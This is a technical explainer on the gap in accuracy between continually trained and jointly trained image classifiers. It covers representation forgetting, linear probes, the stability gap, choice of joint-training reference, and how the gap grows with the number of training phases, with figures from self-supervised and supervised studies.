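# The accuracy gap between continual learning and joint training, and how much of it is representation forgetting

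## Continual learning, joint training and the gap between them

Continual learning is the training of a machine-learning model on data that arrive over time, with the aim of learning from new data without losing what the model learned from earlier data. Developers train most deep networks by collecting all the data first and then training on small random batches from the whole collection, which researchers call joint training or offline training. A network trained on the same data in instalments is usually less accurate than one trained jointly, and this difference in accuracy is the joint-training gap.

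The gap makes it expensive to update a network when new data come in. Training the existing network a little further on the new data alone does not work, though it would be cheaper than repeating an expensive training run. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) report in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that companies instead tend to retrain the whole network from scratch every so often on all the data they have. Even incremental joint training, in which the existing network trains further on the old and new data together, often gives unsatisfactory results. Sometimes retraining is impossible because privacy rules or storage limits mean that the old data are gone.

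The running example is ImageNet-100, a set of about 130,000 photographs in 100 classes taken from the much larger ImageNet. The classes are split at random into five groups of 20. A network trains on the first group, then continues from its current weights on the second, and so on to the fifth, and it can never go back to earlier photographs. Each stage is called a phase (papers also say task, session or experience). After the fifth phase, the network is tested on photographs from all 100 classes. Training this way without any measure to protect earlier learning is called naive sequential training, or fine-tuning. For comparison, a second network of the same design starts from random weights and trains on all 100 classes at once.

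### Forgetting, and two ways to divide the data

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the current data. In the second phase, those data include none of the first 20 classes, so nothing keeps the weights near values that worked for those classes, and some loss is to be expected. Van de Ven and colleagues recount that Hinton and others guessed in 1986 that the loss would be mild, because the many small weight changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new data wiped out much of what simple networks had learned. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because it was so much worse than human forgetting. It is not caused by a lack of capacity, since the same network learns both sets of data when they are interleaved.

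Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Methods that reduce forgetting often reduce plasticity too. Freezing a network's weights, for example, would prevent forgetting but also prevent learning.

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, distinguish class-incremental learning, where the model isn't told which phase a test image belongs to, from the case where it is told. In the running example, a class-incremental model must choose among all 100 classes instead of the 20 in one phase. This makes the problem harder, and most of the evidence on the gap comes from class-incremental learning.

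The same 130,000 photographs can also be shuffled and split into five phases, each with about a fifth of the images of every class. This is called data-incremental learning, or chunking. Each phase is as large as before, and forgetting still occurs even though the distribution of the data no longer changes between phases. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) split CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, into 50 such chunks. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the images of each chunk while training on it, but soon afterwards did no better on those images than on test images it had never seen. Accuracy on the test images kept rising, however, so the network must have retained a good part of what it learned from each chunk.

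### The representation and the classifier head

An image classifier has two parts that can fail separately. The larger part, the backbone, turns an image into a feature vector of perhaps 512 numbers, called the representation. The last layer, the classifier head, holds one set of weights per class, multiplies the features by them to get a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. If accuracy on the first 20 classes falls after the fifth phase, the features may no longer distinguish those classes, or they may still distinguish them and the head may be computing the wrong scores from them.

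The linear probe is the standard tool for telling these apart. Researchers freeze the backbone, replace the old head with a new linear classifier, train it on labelled data from the earlier phases, and measure its accuracy on test images. The probe uses data that the continual learner was not allowed to keep, so it is only a measurement and doesn't solve the problem.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, built a definition on it. Write LP(i, j) for the accuracy of a probe on the data of phase j, using the features of the network as it stood after phase i. Then, for a later phase k,

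representation forgetting of phase j = LP(j, j) − LP(k, j).

If a probe's accuracy on the first 20 classes falls from 85% right after phase 1 to 78% after phase 5, representation forgetting is 7 points. Comparing such figures requires knowing how many classes the probe had to distinguish. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, restrict the probe to the classes of one phase, which keeps the difficulty constant. Other researchers include all the classes seen so far, which makes the task harder with every phase even if the features of the old classes don't change.

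### Rotation and collapse

Davari and colleagues justify using a probe by pointing out that shuffling the order of the features makes the old head fail completely but leaves the information in the representation unchanged. To illustrate this with features of only two numbers, suppose phase 1 taught a network to tell cats from dogs, and its head outputs "cat" when the first number is positive and "dog" otherwise. Phase 2 then changes the features of the same four images in one of two ways. It either rotates them all by 90 degrees or sets the first number to zero.

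| | After phase 1 | After a rotation | After a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | (1, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| Cat B | (1, −0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (0, −0.5) |
| Dog A | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.5, −1) | (0, 0.5) |
| Dog B | (−1, −0.5) | (0.5, −1) | (0, −0.5) |
| Accuracy of the old head | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a new linear probe | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The old head's accuracy falls to chance in both cases. After the rotation, a new head that reads the second number classifies every image correctly. After the collapse, cat A and dog A have identical features, so no classifier can separate them. Representation drift is any change in the features of a fixed input, so both cases show drift, but only the collapse shows representation forgetting.

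Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023) give the general condition in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*. Suppose a weight vector w and a threshold b separated two classes on the old features, so that w·z_old is above b for one class and below it for the other. If some matrix A maps the new features back to the old ones, so that z_old = A z_new, then w·z_old = w·(A z_new) = (Aᵀw)·z_new, and Aᵀw separates the classes on the new features with the same threshold. In the rotation, A is the quarter turn back. In the collapse, no such matrix exists, because it would have to send the point (0, 0.5) to two different points.

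The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If phase 2 had squashed the second number instead of the first, no matrix could have restored the old features, but cats and dogs would still be separated, at 1 and −1. A probe would then detect no forgetting even though the features had lost information. The forgetting a probe detects always depends on which labels it is trained to predict.

Real networks do some of each. Gu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, ten classes at a time, and counted the directions in its 512-dimensional feature space that had much variance. With incremental joint training, the number grew as classes were added, until about 80 directions mattered for classifying all 100. With naive sequential training, it did not grow because the directions that had served the old classes shrank to low variance, which is the collapse or something close to it.

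More recent evidence suggests, by contrast, that much of the damage is recoverable. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, fitted a linear map from a network's features later in training back to its earlier ones, then counted how many fine-grained components of the old representation it recovered. It recovered many but not all, and for most of the training methods recovery got somewhat worse with more training phases. A nonlinear map brought no significant gain, which makes it less likely that the missing components were still present in a form the linear map could not recover. A geometric model in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this mixed result. It represents each feature as a direction in space that training can rotate or rescale. If a rotated feature remains separate from the others, readjusting the layers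 that read it repairs the damage. If it now overlaps with other features, or has become weak relative to them, no later layer can fully recover it.

### Self-supervised learning

Much of the evidence about representations comes from networks trained without labels. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes one such method, SimCLR, which makes two altered views of each photograph by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The backbone turns each view into a feature vector, and a small extra network, the projector, turns that vector into another, which is used to compute the training loss. A batch of N photographs gives 2N views, and the loss is low when the vectors for two views of the same photograph are close together and far from those for the other 2N − 2 views. Some later methods omit the comparison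 with other images but still train the network to make the two views agree. After training, the researchers discard the projector and evaluate the backbone's features with a linear probe. On the full ImageNet, such a probe reached 76.5%, matching a standard network trained with labels, but it needed a backbone four times as wide. Self-supervised training uses no classifier head, so when such a network falls short, the cause cannot be a head left over from an earlier phase.

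### The gap, and a claim about its cause

The quantity to explain is, in percentage points and on the same test set,

joint-training gap = accuracy of the jointly trained model − accuracy of the continually trained model.

Fini, Turrisi da Costa and colleagues (2021) provide the figures for the running example in *Self-Supervised Models are Continual Learners*. They trained a network with labels on ImageNet-100 in five class-incremental phases, with no protection against forgetting. A linear probe on its final features scored 63.1%, compared with 81.9% for the jointly trained network, a gap of 18.8 points. Because both figures come from probes, a misaligned head does not contribute to the gap.

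With the data-incremental split, the same network scored 75.9%, 6.0 points below joint training, so roughly a third of the gap remains even when every phase contains every class. For SimCLR the share is just over half (8.6 of 16.0 points). Lee and Storkey also found about half, for a network that trained with labels in ten phases and mixed stored images from earlier phases into later training. The share evidently depends on the method, but the change of classes between phases does not account for the whole gap in any of these cases.

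In *Self-Supervised Class Incremental Learning*, Ni, Tang and Zhuang (2021) trained a SimCLR-style network on ImageNet-100 in phases and evaluated it with a linear probe on all the classes. It beat the supervised methods they compared it with, but they reported that it fell short of joint training by 10 points with five phases and 15 with ten. They treated this gap as a proxy for catastrophic forgetting and proposed that researchers narrow it by reducing representation forgetting.

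That step needs an argument, and some of their own results fit poorly with it. In the five-phase experiment, the probe's accuracy on every group of classes rose as training went on, including the groups from early phases. The network, they noted, did not lose its ability to classify the old classes, yet a gap of about 10 points remained. Fini and colleagues' SimCLR network, trained on the same images and also in five phases, did forget. But its probe accuracy on the classes of the first four phases ended on average only 8.1 points below its earlier best, which is about half the size of that network's gap.

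None of this refutes the claim, because a rising curve can hide forgetting. A network may lose features specific to the old classes while it gains general ones that help with all classes. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues tested this by saving a copy of the network after every phase and joining the copies' features, so that no features could be lost. On classes outside the training sequence, this ensemble improved far more from phase to phase than the ordinary network did. Forgetting therefore also slows later learning, which a before-and-after comparison on the old classes doesn't measure.

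The gap could also come from a decline in plasticity over a long run of phases. Or the network may never have learned certain features because it never saw the relevant images side by side, which Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) call a lack of co-observation in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*. A method that only prevents forgetting could not supply those features. In *Lifelong Representations*, a survey of self-supervised continual learning, Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues (2026) report that the gap persists and that in several studies it widened as the number of phases grew.

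## Choosing the joint-training reference

The joint-training gap depends on the jointly trained model as much as on the continual learner. How researchers train the joint model and when they test both models can change the gap by more than ten points, even before they try any method for reducing it.

### From scratch or incrementally

The usual reference is a network trained from scratch, as in the running example. Under incremental joint training, the reference network would instead start phase 3 from its phase 2 weights and train on all 60 classes seen so far. It would therefore go through the same series of restarts as the continual learner.

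In their 2026 work on co-observation, Hess and colleagues trained both references on data split at random into four phases. Besides training with labels, they used two self-supervised methods. Barlow Twins makes the features of two views agree while discouraging features from duplicating one another, and I-JEPA predicts the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. Linear probes gave these accuracies, in per cent:

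| | Joint, from scratch | Incremental joint | Naive sequential | Gap to from-scratch | Gap to incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, labels | 75.18 | 74.29 | 64.64 | 10.54 | 9.65 |
| ImageNet-100, labels | 83.68 | 82.75 | 78.27 | 5.41 | 4.48 |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 76.42 | 73.50 | 69.25 | 7.17 | 4.25 |
| ImageNet-100, I-JEPA | 69.35 | 62.64 | 53.83 | 15.52 | 8.81 |

With labels, the choice of reference changes the gap by less than a point. With I-JEPA, it changes it by almost seven.

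The difference can be even larger when each phase brings new classes. *Joint Diffusion Models in Continual Learning* (Skierś and Deja, 2024) splits a low-resolution ImageNet-100 into five phases. Joint training from scratch reached 66.9%, while incremental joint training reached only 50.6%. The paper's method, which replays images from a generator built into the classifier, scored 54.5%, which is 12.3 points below joint training from scratch but 3.9 points above incremental joint training. On CIFAR-100 in five phases, the two references were within a point of each other, so no fixed correction can convert a gap measured against one into a gap measured against the other.

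Someone who would otherwise retrain from scratch should compare the continual learner with a model trained that way. Incremental joint training is a more useful reference for diagnosis, because the reference model is then trained repeatedly, as the continual learner is.

### Equal training

An epoch is one pass over the training data. Suppose every phase in the running example lasts 100 epochs. The naive sequential network then processes 13 million images in total, the same as a joint network trained for 100 epochs. But incremental joint training uses one fifth of the data in phase 1, two fifths in phase 2 and so on, so it processes three times as many images. Giving every method the same number of epochs per phase therefore heavily favours incremental joint training.

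Giving every phase the same number of update steps removes that advantage, but the network then sees early images more often than late ones. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, Hess and colleagues used 9,750 steps of 128 images in each of four phases, which equals 100 epochs on the full set. Under incremental joint training, the network sees each image from the first phase about 208 times and each image from the last about 25 times. Hess and colleagues attribute the shortfall of incremental joint training to lost plasticity, but seeing the late images fewer times could contribute too.

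Equal numbers of updates do not guarantee equal computation either. In *Continual Drive*, a benchmark for updating the software that plans a self-driving car's path, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave each full run 32,420 updates. Replay still processed 19% more examples because it added stored examples to the new ones. Sometimes researchers leave computation unequal on purpose. The method in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (Harun and Kanan, 2023) needed 16.7 times fewer updates than the joint model. That comparison fairly tests what a method can achieve with little computation, but any remaining gap then includes the effect of shorter training.

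Starting weights and architecture should match as well, or the gap will partly measure the benefit of pre-training or of a larger network. Published comparisons often match conditions less closely. In *A New Benchmark for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined eight methods that researchers had been comparing with one another. Training on the first group of classes ranged from 100 to 600 epochs, and four methods preprocessed the images differently from the rest. Five used the test set to choose the best epoch, which inflates their scores.

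Tuning is harder to equalise. Hess and colleagues used uniform training schedules and accepted that other settings might raise the accuracies. The alternative is to tune each learner separately with the same number of trials. Either approach is defensible, but comparing a carefully tuned continual learner with a joint model on default settings will make the gap look too small.

### Final accuracy and the average over phases

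A_t is the accuracy after phase t on all the classes seen so far. With T phases, final accuracy is A_T, and the average over phases is (A_1 + … + A_T)/T. Recent papers such as *Dual-Mode Low-Rank Learner with Bridge-Prototype Ensemble for Vision-Language Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) report both. The term "average accuracy" is ambiguous because the survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) uses it for the average over the groups of classes after a single phase, which equals A_t when the groups are the same size.

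The two summaries can give very different gaps. These are invented but realistic figures for the running example, with a separate joint model trained from scratch for each column:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes to choose among | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | |
| Joint training | 88 | 86 | 85 | 83 | 82 | 84.8 |
| Continual learner | 88 | 80 | 72 | 66 | 60 | 73.2 |
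| Gap | 0 | 6 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 11.6 |

The final gap is 22 points and the average gap is 11.6. The average includes phase 1, where the gap is zero for every method because there is nothing to forget yet. It is a worse mistake to subtract the continual learner's average accuracy from the joint accuracy on all 100 classes, which is the only joint figure most papers give. The result, 82 − 73.2 = 8.8 points, compares accuracy on easier problems with accuracy on the hardest one.

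Final accuracy is the right measure of how much a finished model has lost, but it depends on what the model was trained on last. In the driving benchmark, training on one group of scenarios badly damaged one of the planners. When that group came last, the planner's final score was 0.51 higher with replay than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the group came fourth in another order, the next phase repaired the damage and the difference was only 0.05. Li and colleagues also found that the rankings of training methods changed far more between orders than between random seeds.

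Average accuracy over classes can hide failures too. *Toward industrial use of continual learning* (2024) reports large swings in the accuracy of individual classes during training, even for methods with high averages, and proposes tracking the minimum class accuracy instead.

### The stability gap

Researchers usually test a continual learner only at the end of each phase. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested after every training step. Accuracy on old data fell sharply just after a phase change, then recovered at least partly during the new phase. They named this drop the stability gap. Unlike the joint-training gap, which compares two models, the stability gap is a temporary drop in one model's accuracy.

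One experiment split the 100 classes of MiniImageNet into 20 phases and used replay. Final accuracy was 32.9%. The lowest accuracy on each earlier phase, at any step after the network had learned it, averaged 0.5%. Testing only every 1,000 steps raised this average to 3.6%, because infrequent tests miss the lowest points.

That network stored only a small sample of old images, so imperfect replay might have been the cause. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, showed that it can't be the whole explanation. They used incremental joint training on five phases of CIFAR images, with all the old data available, and accuracy on the first phase still dropped severely when a new phase began.

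A likely reason for the drop is that the network already fits the old data when the phase changes. The old data therefore produce small gradients and the new data large ones, so the first updates mostly serve the new data. The old data begin to counter this only once the errors on them have grown. Earlier work suggests that a path of low loss usually connects the old weights to a good joint solution, but ordinary gradient descent leaves it, so the choice of optimizer matters. In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) reduced the drop by changing how the network updates its weights, while still training on all the data seen so far.

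Accuracy on old classes doesn't always recover fully. Harun and Kanan took a network pre-trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and taught it 365 kinds of place in five sessions of 600 steps each, with all earlier images available for replay. Accuracy on the old classes fell at each session and did not return to its original level. Large initial errors on the new classes and excessive plasticity both contributed to the drop.

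*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, November 2026) found the same pattern in agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. The agents had to balance a pole on a cart in three versions of the task. The physics and rewards were identical, but each version applied a different rotation or reflection to the numbers describing the cart and pole. The researchers trained four algorithms on all the versions introduced so far, in equal proportions, with 50 random seeds. They tested the agents every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each phase.

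All four algorithms showed a sharp drop on earlier versions after at least one phase change, followed by partial or complete recovery. Pusch and colleagues had emptied the agents' stores of past experience at each change and collected new experience from every version, which might have caused the drop. However, the drop persisted when they kept the stores and the optimizer's state. For two of the algorithms, networks on the straight line between the weights before and after a phase still performed well on the first version, so a path that preserved this performance existed, but training did not follow it.

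The joint-training gap is therefore best measured by testing both models at the end of a complete phase, when the learning-rate schedule has finished. Testing earlier would count a temporary drop in accuracy as lasting forgetting, and would also lower the measured accuracy of an incremental joint reference. If each phase has a short training budget, a plot of accuracy against training steps shows whether the model was still recovering when the phase ended. For a system that serves users while it trains, the minimum accuracy between phases also matters, because users will be using the model when its accuracy is lowest.

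### When joint training is not a ceiling

A continual learner can sometimes beat joint training, even though researchers often call joint training an upper bound. This can happen in few-shot class-incremental learning, where the first phase has many images per class and later phases have only a handful. Kim and colleagues used 60 CIFAR-100 classes with many images each, then added five classes per phase with five images per class. A model trained jointly on this mixture separates the new classes poorly from the old ones because it has so few images of the new classes.

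Standard joint training scored 48.1% over all 100 classes. With three techniques for imbalanced data, it scored 55.8%, and most of the gain came from adjusting the loss for the number of images per class. A continual learner that scored 52% would therefore beat the standard joint model but trail the improved one by almost four points.

Even these figures make the weaker model look better than it is. A network with 75% accuracy on the 60 large classes and 10% on the 40 small ones still averages 49%. *Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2024) introduced generalized accuracy, which keeps the large classes from dominating the score. The same techniques raised joint training's generalized accuracy from 31.8% to 46.8%.

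Joint training can also fall short because the tasks conflict. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, with loss θ²/2 on task A and (θ − 2)²/2 on task B. Training on both equally leads to θ = 1 and a loss of 1/2 on each task, whereas a separate model for each would reach zero. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) analyse this compromise. Mixing tasks also makes the gradients noisier, and they use "instability", I, for the total penalty that the compromise and the noise impose on the current task.

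However, a joint learner usually begins a new task with a head start. Let D be the extra error that a learner starting afresh accumulates while it catches up. If I is positive, the fresh learner makes up this deficit after N = D/I steps, and on longer tasks it does better overall.

They compared joint training with fresh starts, using equal updates and batch sizes and scoring each on the current task throughout training. On photographs of ten classes that changed gradually between 2004 and 2014, joint training averaged 68.1% and fresh starts 46.5%. Fresh starts did better on five unrelated image datasets, where they scored 47.0% and joint training 43.0%, and on ten robot tasks, where they scored 51% and joint training 27%, though the robot results varied widely.

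Unlike the test behind the joint-training gap, this one gives no credit for remembering old tasks. Lanzillotta and colleagues accept that joint training is still the right standard when remembering old tasks matters for its own sake. In the running example, each photograph keeps the same correct label throughout, so a network with enough capacity can fit all the phases together and should lose little accuracy by compromising between them.

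The driving benchmark also compares the updated models with the same models before any update, which researchers rarely do. Li and colleagues updated two planners on seven groups of recorded driving scenarios, then scored them in a closed-loop simulation, where each decision affects where the car is next. They updated all the weights in PlanTF but only small added layers in Diffusion Planner.

| Closed-loop score (0 to 1) | Before updating | After sequential training | After joint training |
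|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 0.528 | 0.258 | 0.480 |
| Diffusion Planner | 0.823 | 0.318 | 0.822 |

Joint training recovered most of the loss but did not improve on the starting model. The test's 64 scenarios are too few to establish that PlanTF got worse under joint training, but they show no evidence of a gain. The jointly trained PlanTF models predicted the recorded drivers' paths more accurately than before, with average errors of 2.9 and 3.2 metres against 3.6, but did not drive better in simulation. Even if a continual method matched joint training here, there would be no reason to replace the planner already in use.

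### What a paper must report

A reader can interpret a joint-training gap if the paper gives:

- the kind of joint reference, its architecture and starting weights, and the starting model's own score if it was pre-trained;
- the epochs, update steps and examples processed in each phase, for both models;
- how the researchers chose settings and checkpoints, with how many trials for each model and on what data;
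- the accuracy of both models after every phase, on the same test images, so that readers can compute final and average gaps themselves;
- when testing took place, and the lowest accuracy on old data between phases if the model stays in use during training;
- separate accuracies for large and small classes where the data are imbalanced;
- the spread across random seeds and across orders of the phases.

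## Measuring the gap at different numbers of phases

A joint model trained from scratch has the same accuracy however many phases the continual learner goes through. If the continual learner loses three points when the number of phases rises from five to ten, the joint-training gap grows by three points. The gap grows with the number of phases in most published comparisons, but the amount varies a great deal, partly because other conditions change too.

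### What changes with the number of phases

On a fixed dataset, more phases means smaller phases. These are the figures for ImageNet-100 with equal phases of 100 epochs each:

| Phases | Classes per phase | Images per phase | Images processed per phase, sequential | Total, sequential | Total, incremental joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 26,000 | 2.6 million | 13 million | 39 million |
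| 10 | 10 | 13,000 | 1.3 million | 13 million | 71.5 million |
| 20 | 5 | 6,500 | 650,000 | 13 million | 136.5 million |
| 50 | 2 | 2,600 | 260,000 | 13 million | 331.5 million |
| 100 | 1 | 1,300 | 130,000 | 13 million | 656.5 million |

When each phase has fewer classes, the network has fewer distinctions to learn at a time. With one class per phase, a network trained with labels has no classes to tell apart within a phase, and SimCLR can contrast each photograph only with others of the same class. A large network also overfits more easily when each phase has fewer images.

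The total amount of sequential training stays constant when the number of epochs per phase is fixed. If researchers fix the number of updates per phase instead, a network with 100 phases trains 20 times as long as one with five. Incremental joint training uses three times as many updates as fixed-epoch sequential training at five phases and (T + 1)/2 times as many at T phases, so this reference gets more training as phases are added.

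The size of the first phase also matters, because every later phase builds on the weights from it. The survey *Class-incremental learning* describes two conventions, one that divides the classes equally and one that puts half of them in the first phase. With 100 classes and five per later phase, the equal split has 20 phases and the other has 11. In the 11-phase version, the network learns 50 classes together before it can forget any, so comparing the two would mix the effect of a larger first phase with the effect of fewer phases.

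Splitting a fixed dataset into more phases leaves fewer images in each, so an experiment can't change the number of phases alone. Researchers can keep the network, the total amount of training, the memory for old images and the joint-training reference the same, so that only the order of the images differs.

### The 2021 self-supervised study

Ni and colleagues compared training in five phases with training in ten, on both ImageNet-100 and the full 1,000-class ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, for 300 epochs per phase, so the five-phase and ten-phase networks processed the same total number of images. Each phase started from the previous phase's backbone and projector, with no replay or distillation.

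Two linear probes were run after each phase. The linear evaluation protocol trains and tests the probe on the classes seen so far, while the generalization evaluation protocol uses all the classes in the dataset, including those the network has not yet seen. Accuracy under the two protocols can move in opposite directions. In the five-phase run on ImageNet-100, accuracy on the classes seen so far fell from 87.5% after phase 1, with 20 classes to choose among, to about 71% after phase 5, while accuracy on all 100 classes rose from about 60% to about 70%. After the last phase the network has seen every class, so the two protocols are identical and give the same gap.

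Ni and colleagues also divided the data in three ways:

- The random scheme assigns classes to phases at random.
- The semantic scheme groups classes by meaning, using the word database WordNet, so that animals and manufactured goods, for example, arrive in different phases.
- The cluster scheme ignores the labels. It runs a clustering algorithm on features from a network already trained with labels, and each cluster becomes a phase. One class can end up in several phases, so only the probe on all classes applies.

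With ten phases on ImageNet-100, the change from random to semantic groups lowered the self-supervised network's accuracy from 65% to 63%. It lowered that of iCaRL, a supervised method that stores old images and uses distillation, from 52% to 40%. For iCaRL this was a bigger loss than doubling the number of phases caused, which took it from 58% to 50%. (The ten-phase figure for iCaRL is 50% in one passage and 52% in another.)

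The main result has a more serious inconsistency. The paper's introduction and its results section give different accuracies for the same ImageNet-100 experiments:

| | Joint | 5 phases | 10 phases | Gap, 5 phases | Gap, 10 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, introduction | 79.8 | 71.2 | 69.8 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet-100, results section | – | about 70 | about 65 | 10 | 15 |
| ImageNet | 71.2 | 65.03 | 60.85 | 6.2 | 10.4 |

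The difference between the two sets of figures could be rounding for five phases, but for ten phases it is almost five points, and the paper doesn't explain it. Depending on which figures are right, doubling the number of phases widened the gap by 1.4 points or by 5. The larger number looks more plausible, because the results section gives 65% twice and because the gap on the full ImageNet widened by 4.2 points. This is an inference, so it would be better to give both numbers when citing the study as evidence of a widening gap.

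A shortage of data within each phase cannot be the whole cause of the gap. In the ImageNet row, each of the ten phases has 100 classes and about 128,000 images, roughly the size of all of ImageNet-100, yet the gap was still over 10 points.

### Six self-supervised losses in five phases

Fini and colleagues tested a wider range of training losses, using ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family. On ImageNet-100, they trained the continual model for 400 epochs per phase and the joint model for 400 epochs in total, so both processed the same number of images.

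Besides SimCLR and Barlow Twins, they used four self-supervised losses. MoCoV2+ contrasts images with one another, like SimCLR, but computes some of the features with a slowly updated copy of the network. BYOL trains the network to predict the features of such a copy, without contrasting images. VICReg makes the features of two views of an image agree while keeping the features varied and uncorrelated. SwAV learns a set of clusters and trains the network to predict one view's cluster from the other view.

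For each loss they compared naive sequential training with their own method, CaSSLe, which trains the network so that a small extra network can predict its earlier features from its current ones. The forgetting score is again the average drop from best to final probe accuracy on the first four phases' classes. These are the class-incremental results on ImageNet-100, with accuracies in per cent and gaps in points:

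| Loss | Naive | CaSSLe | Joint | Gap, naive | Gap, CaSSLe | Forgetting, naive | Forgetting, CaSSLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 63.1 | 68.2 | 80.4 | 17.3 | 12.2 | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| SwAV | 64.4 | 66.0 | 74.3 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| BYOL | 66.0 | 66.4 | 80.3 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| VICReg | 61.3 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 18.1 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| MoCoV2+ | 62.0 | 68.8 | 79.3 | 17.3 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
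| SimCLR | 61.5 | 68.0 | 77.5 | 16.0 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Labels | 63.1 | – | 81.9 | 18.8 | – | 5.6 | – |

CaSSLe narrowed the gap for every loss, by between 0.4 points (BYOL) and 6.8 points (MoCoV2+). But a gap of at least 8 points remained for each, even where the forgetting score was close to zero.

The gap also depends on joint accuracy, so a network with a smaller gap can be less accurate. SwAV has the smallest gaps in the table largely because its joint accuracy is the lowest. With CaSSLe, BYOL was slightly more accurate than SwAV (66.4% against 66.0%), but its gap was 5.6 points wider.

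On CIFAR-100, again in five phases, the naive gaps ranged from 9.4 points for SwAV to 22.6 for MoCoV2+, and the gap for training with labels was 21.5. Forgetting scores were all 1.0 or less for the self-supervised methods, compared with 6.8 for training with labels.

Fini and colleagues also tested whether the later phases improved the network. They trained a network on a single phase's 20 classes for five times as many epochs, so that it made as many updates as the continual learner, and then probed it on all 100 classes. With SimCLR it reached 63.1%, compared with 61.5% for the network trained naively on all five phases. With Barlow Twins the figures were 63.5% and 63.1%. For these two losses, training on 80 more classes brought no benefit over continuing with the first 20. With BYOL, the network trained on all five phases did better, reaching 66.0% compared with 60.6%.

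Network size matters about as much as the choice of loss. Naive SimCLR training in five phases reached 70.7% with a ResNet-50, over nine points more than with a ResNet-18. This is close to the 70% to 71% that Ni and colleagues found with the same architecture and loss. The effect of network size also explains why two studies of SimCLR on ImageNet-100 in five phases reported different gaps, one of 16 points and the other of 9 or 10.

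Later methods have not changed five-phase accuracy much. *Contrastive Consolidation of Top-Down Modulations Achieves Sparsely Supervised Continual Learning* (Tran, Neftci and Wybo, 2025) reports results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in five phases, with CaSSLe at 60.1% and PNR, a newer distillation method, at 60.3%. Fini and colleagues' best CaSSLe result in 2021, with BYOL, was 62.2%.

### From two phases to a hundred

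Fini and colleagues varied the number of phases only on CIFAR-100. They kept 500 epochs per phase, so total training was constant. Each cell gives the final accuracy, with the gap to joint training in brackets:

| | 2 phases | 5 phases | 10 phases | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, naive | – | 48.9 (16.9) | 39.3 (26.5) | 65.8 |
| SimCLR, CaSSLe | 61.8 (4.0) | 58.3 (7.5) | 52.7 (13.1) | 65.8 |
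| Barlow Twins, naive | – | 54.3 (16.6) | 49.9 (21.0) | 70.9 |
| Barlow Twins, CaSSLe | 67.2 (3.7) | 60.4 (10.5) | 53.7 (17.2) | 70.9 |

With CaSSLe, the gap to joint training roughly tripled from two phases to ten for SimCLR, and more than quadrupled for Barlow Twins. Fini and colleagues point out that self-supervised training needs a lot of data and becomes less stable when each phase has little, so forgetting may not be the only reason the gap grows.

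Much longer sequences come from Gomez-Villa, Twardowski and colleagues (2023), in *Plasticity-Optimized Complementary Networks for Unsupervised Continual Learning*. Their method, POCON, trains a separate network on each new phase without any constraint and then transfers what it has learned to the main network. They compared it with naive training, with CaSSLe and with PFR, a close relative of CaSSLe. All four used Barlow Twins and a ResNet-18, and none stored old images. On ImageNet-100 the joint model scored 71.06%:

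| | 5 phases | 10 phases | 20 phases | 50 phases | 100 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 56.10 (15.0) | 48.13 (22.9) | 42.73 (28.3) | 39.64 (31.4) | 21.03 (50.0) |
| CaSSLe | 67.56 (3.5) | 59.78 (11.3) | 53.92 (17.1) | 46.64 (24.4) | 36.44 (34.6) |
| PFR | 66.12 (4.9) | 60.46 (10.6) | 54.84 (16.2) | 42.18 (28.9) | 38.34 (32.7) |
| POCON | 66.30 (4.8) | 61.36 (9.7) | 59.32 (11.7) | 53.50 (17.6) | 45.40 (25.7) |

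Accuracy falls steeply for every method as the number of phases increases, though least steeply for POCON. POCON had no advantage over CaSSLe with five phases but was nine points ahead with 100.

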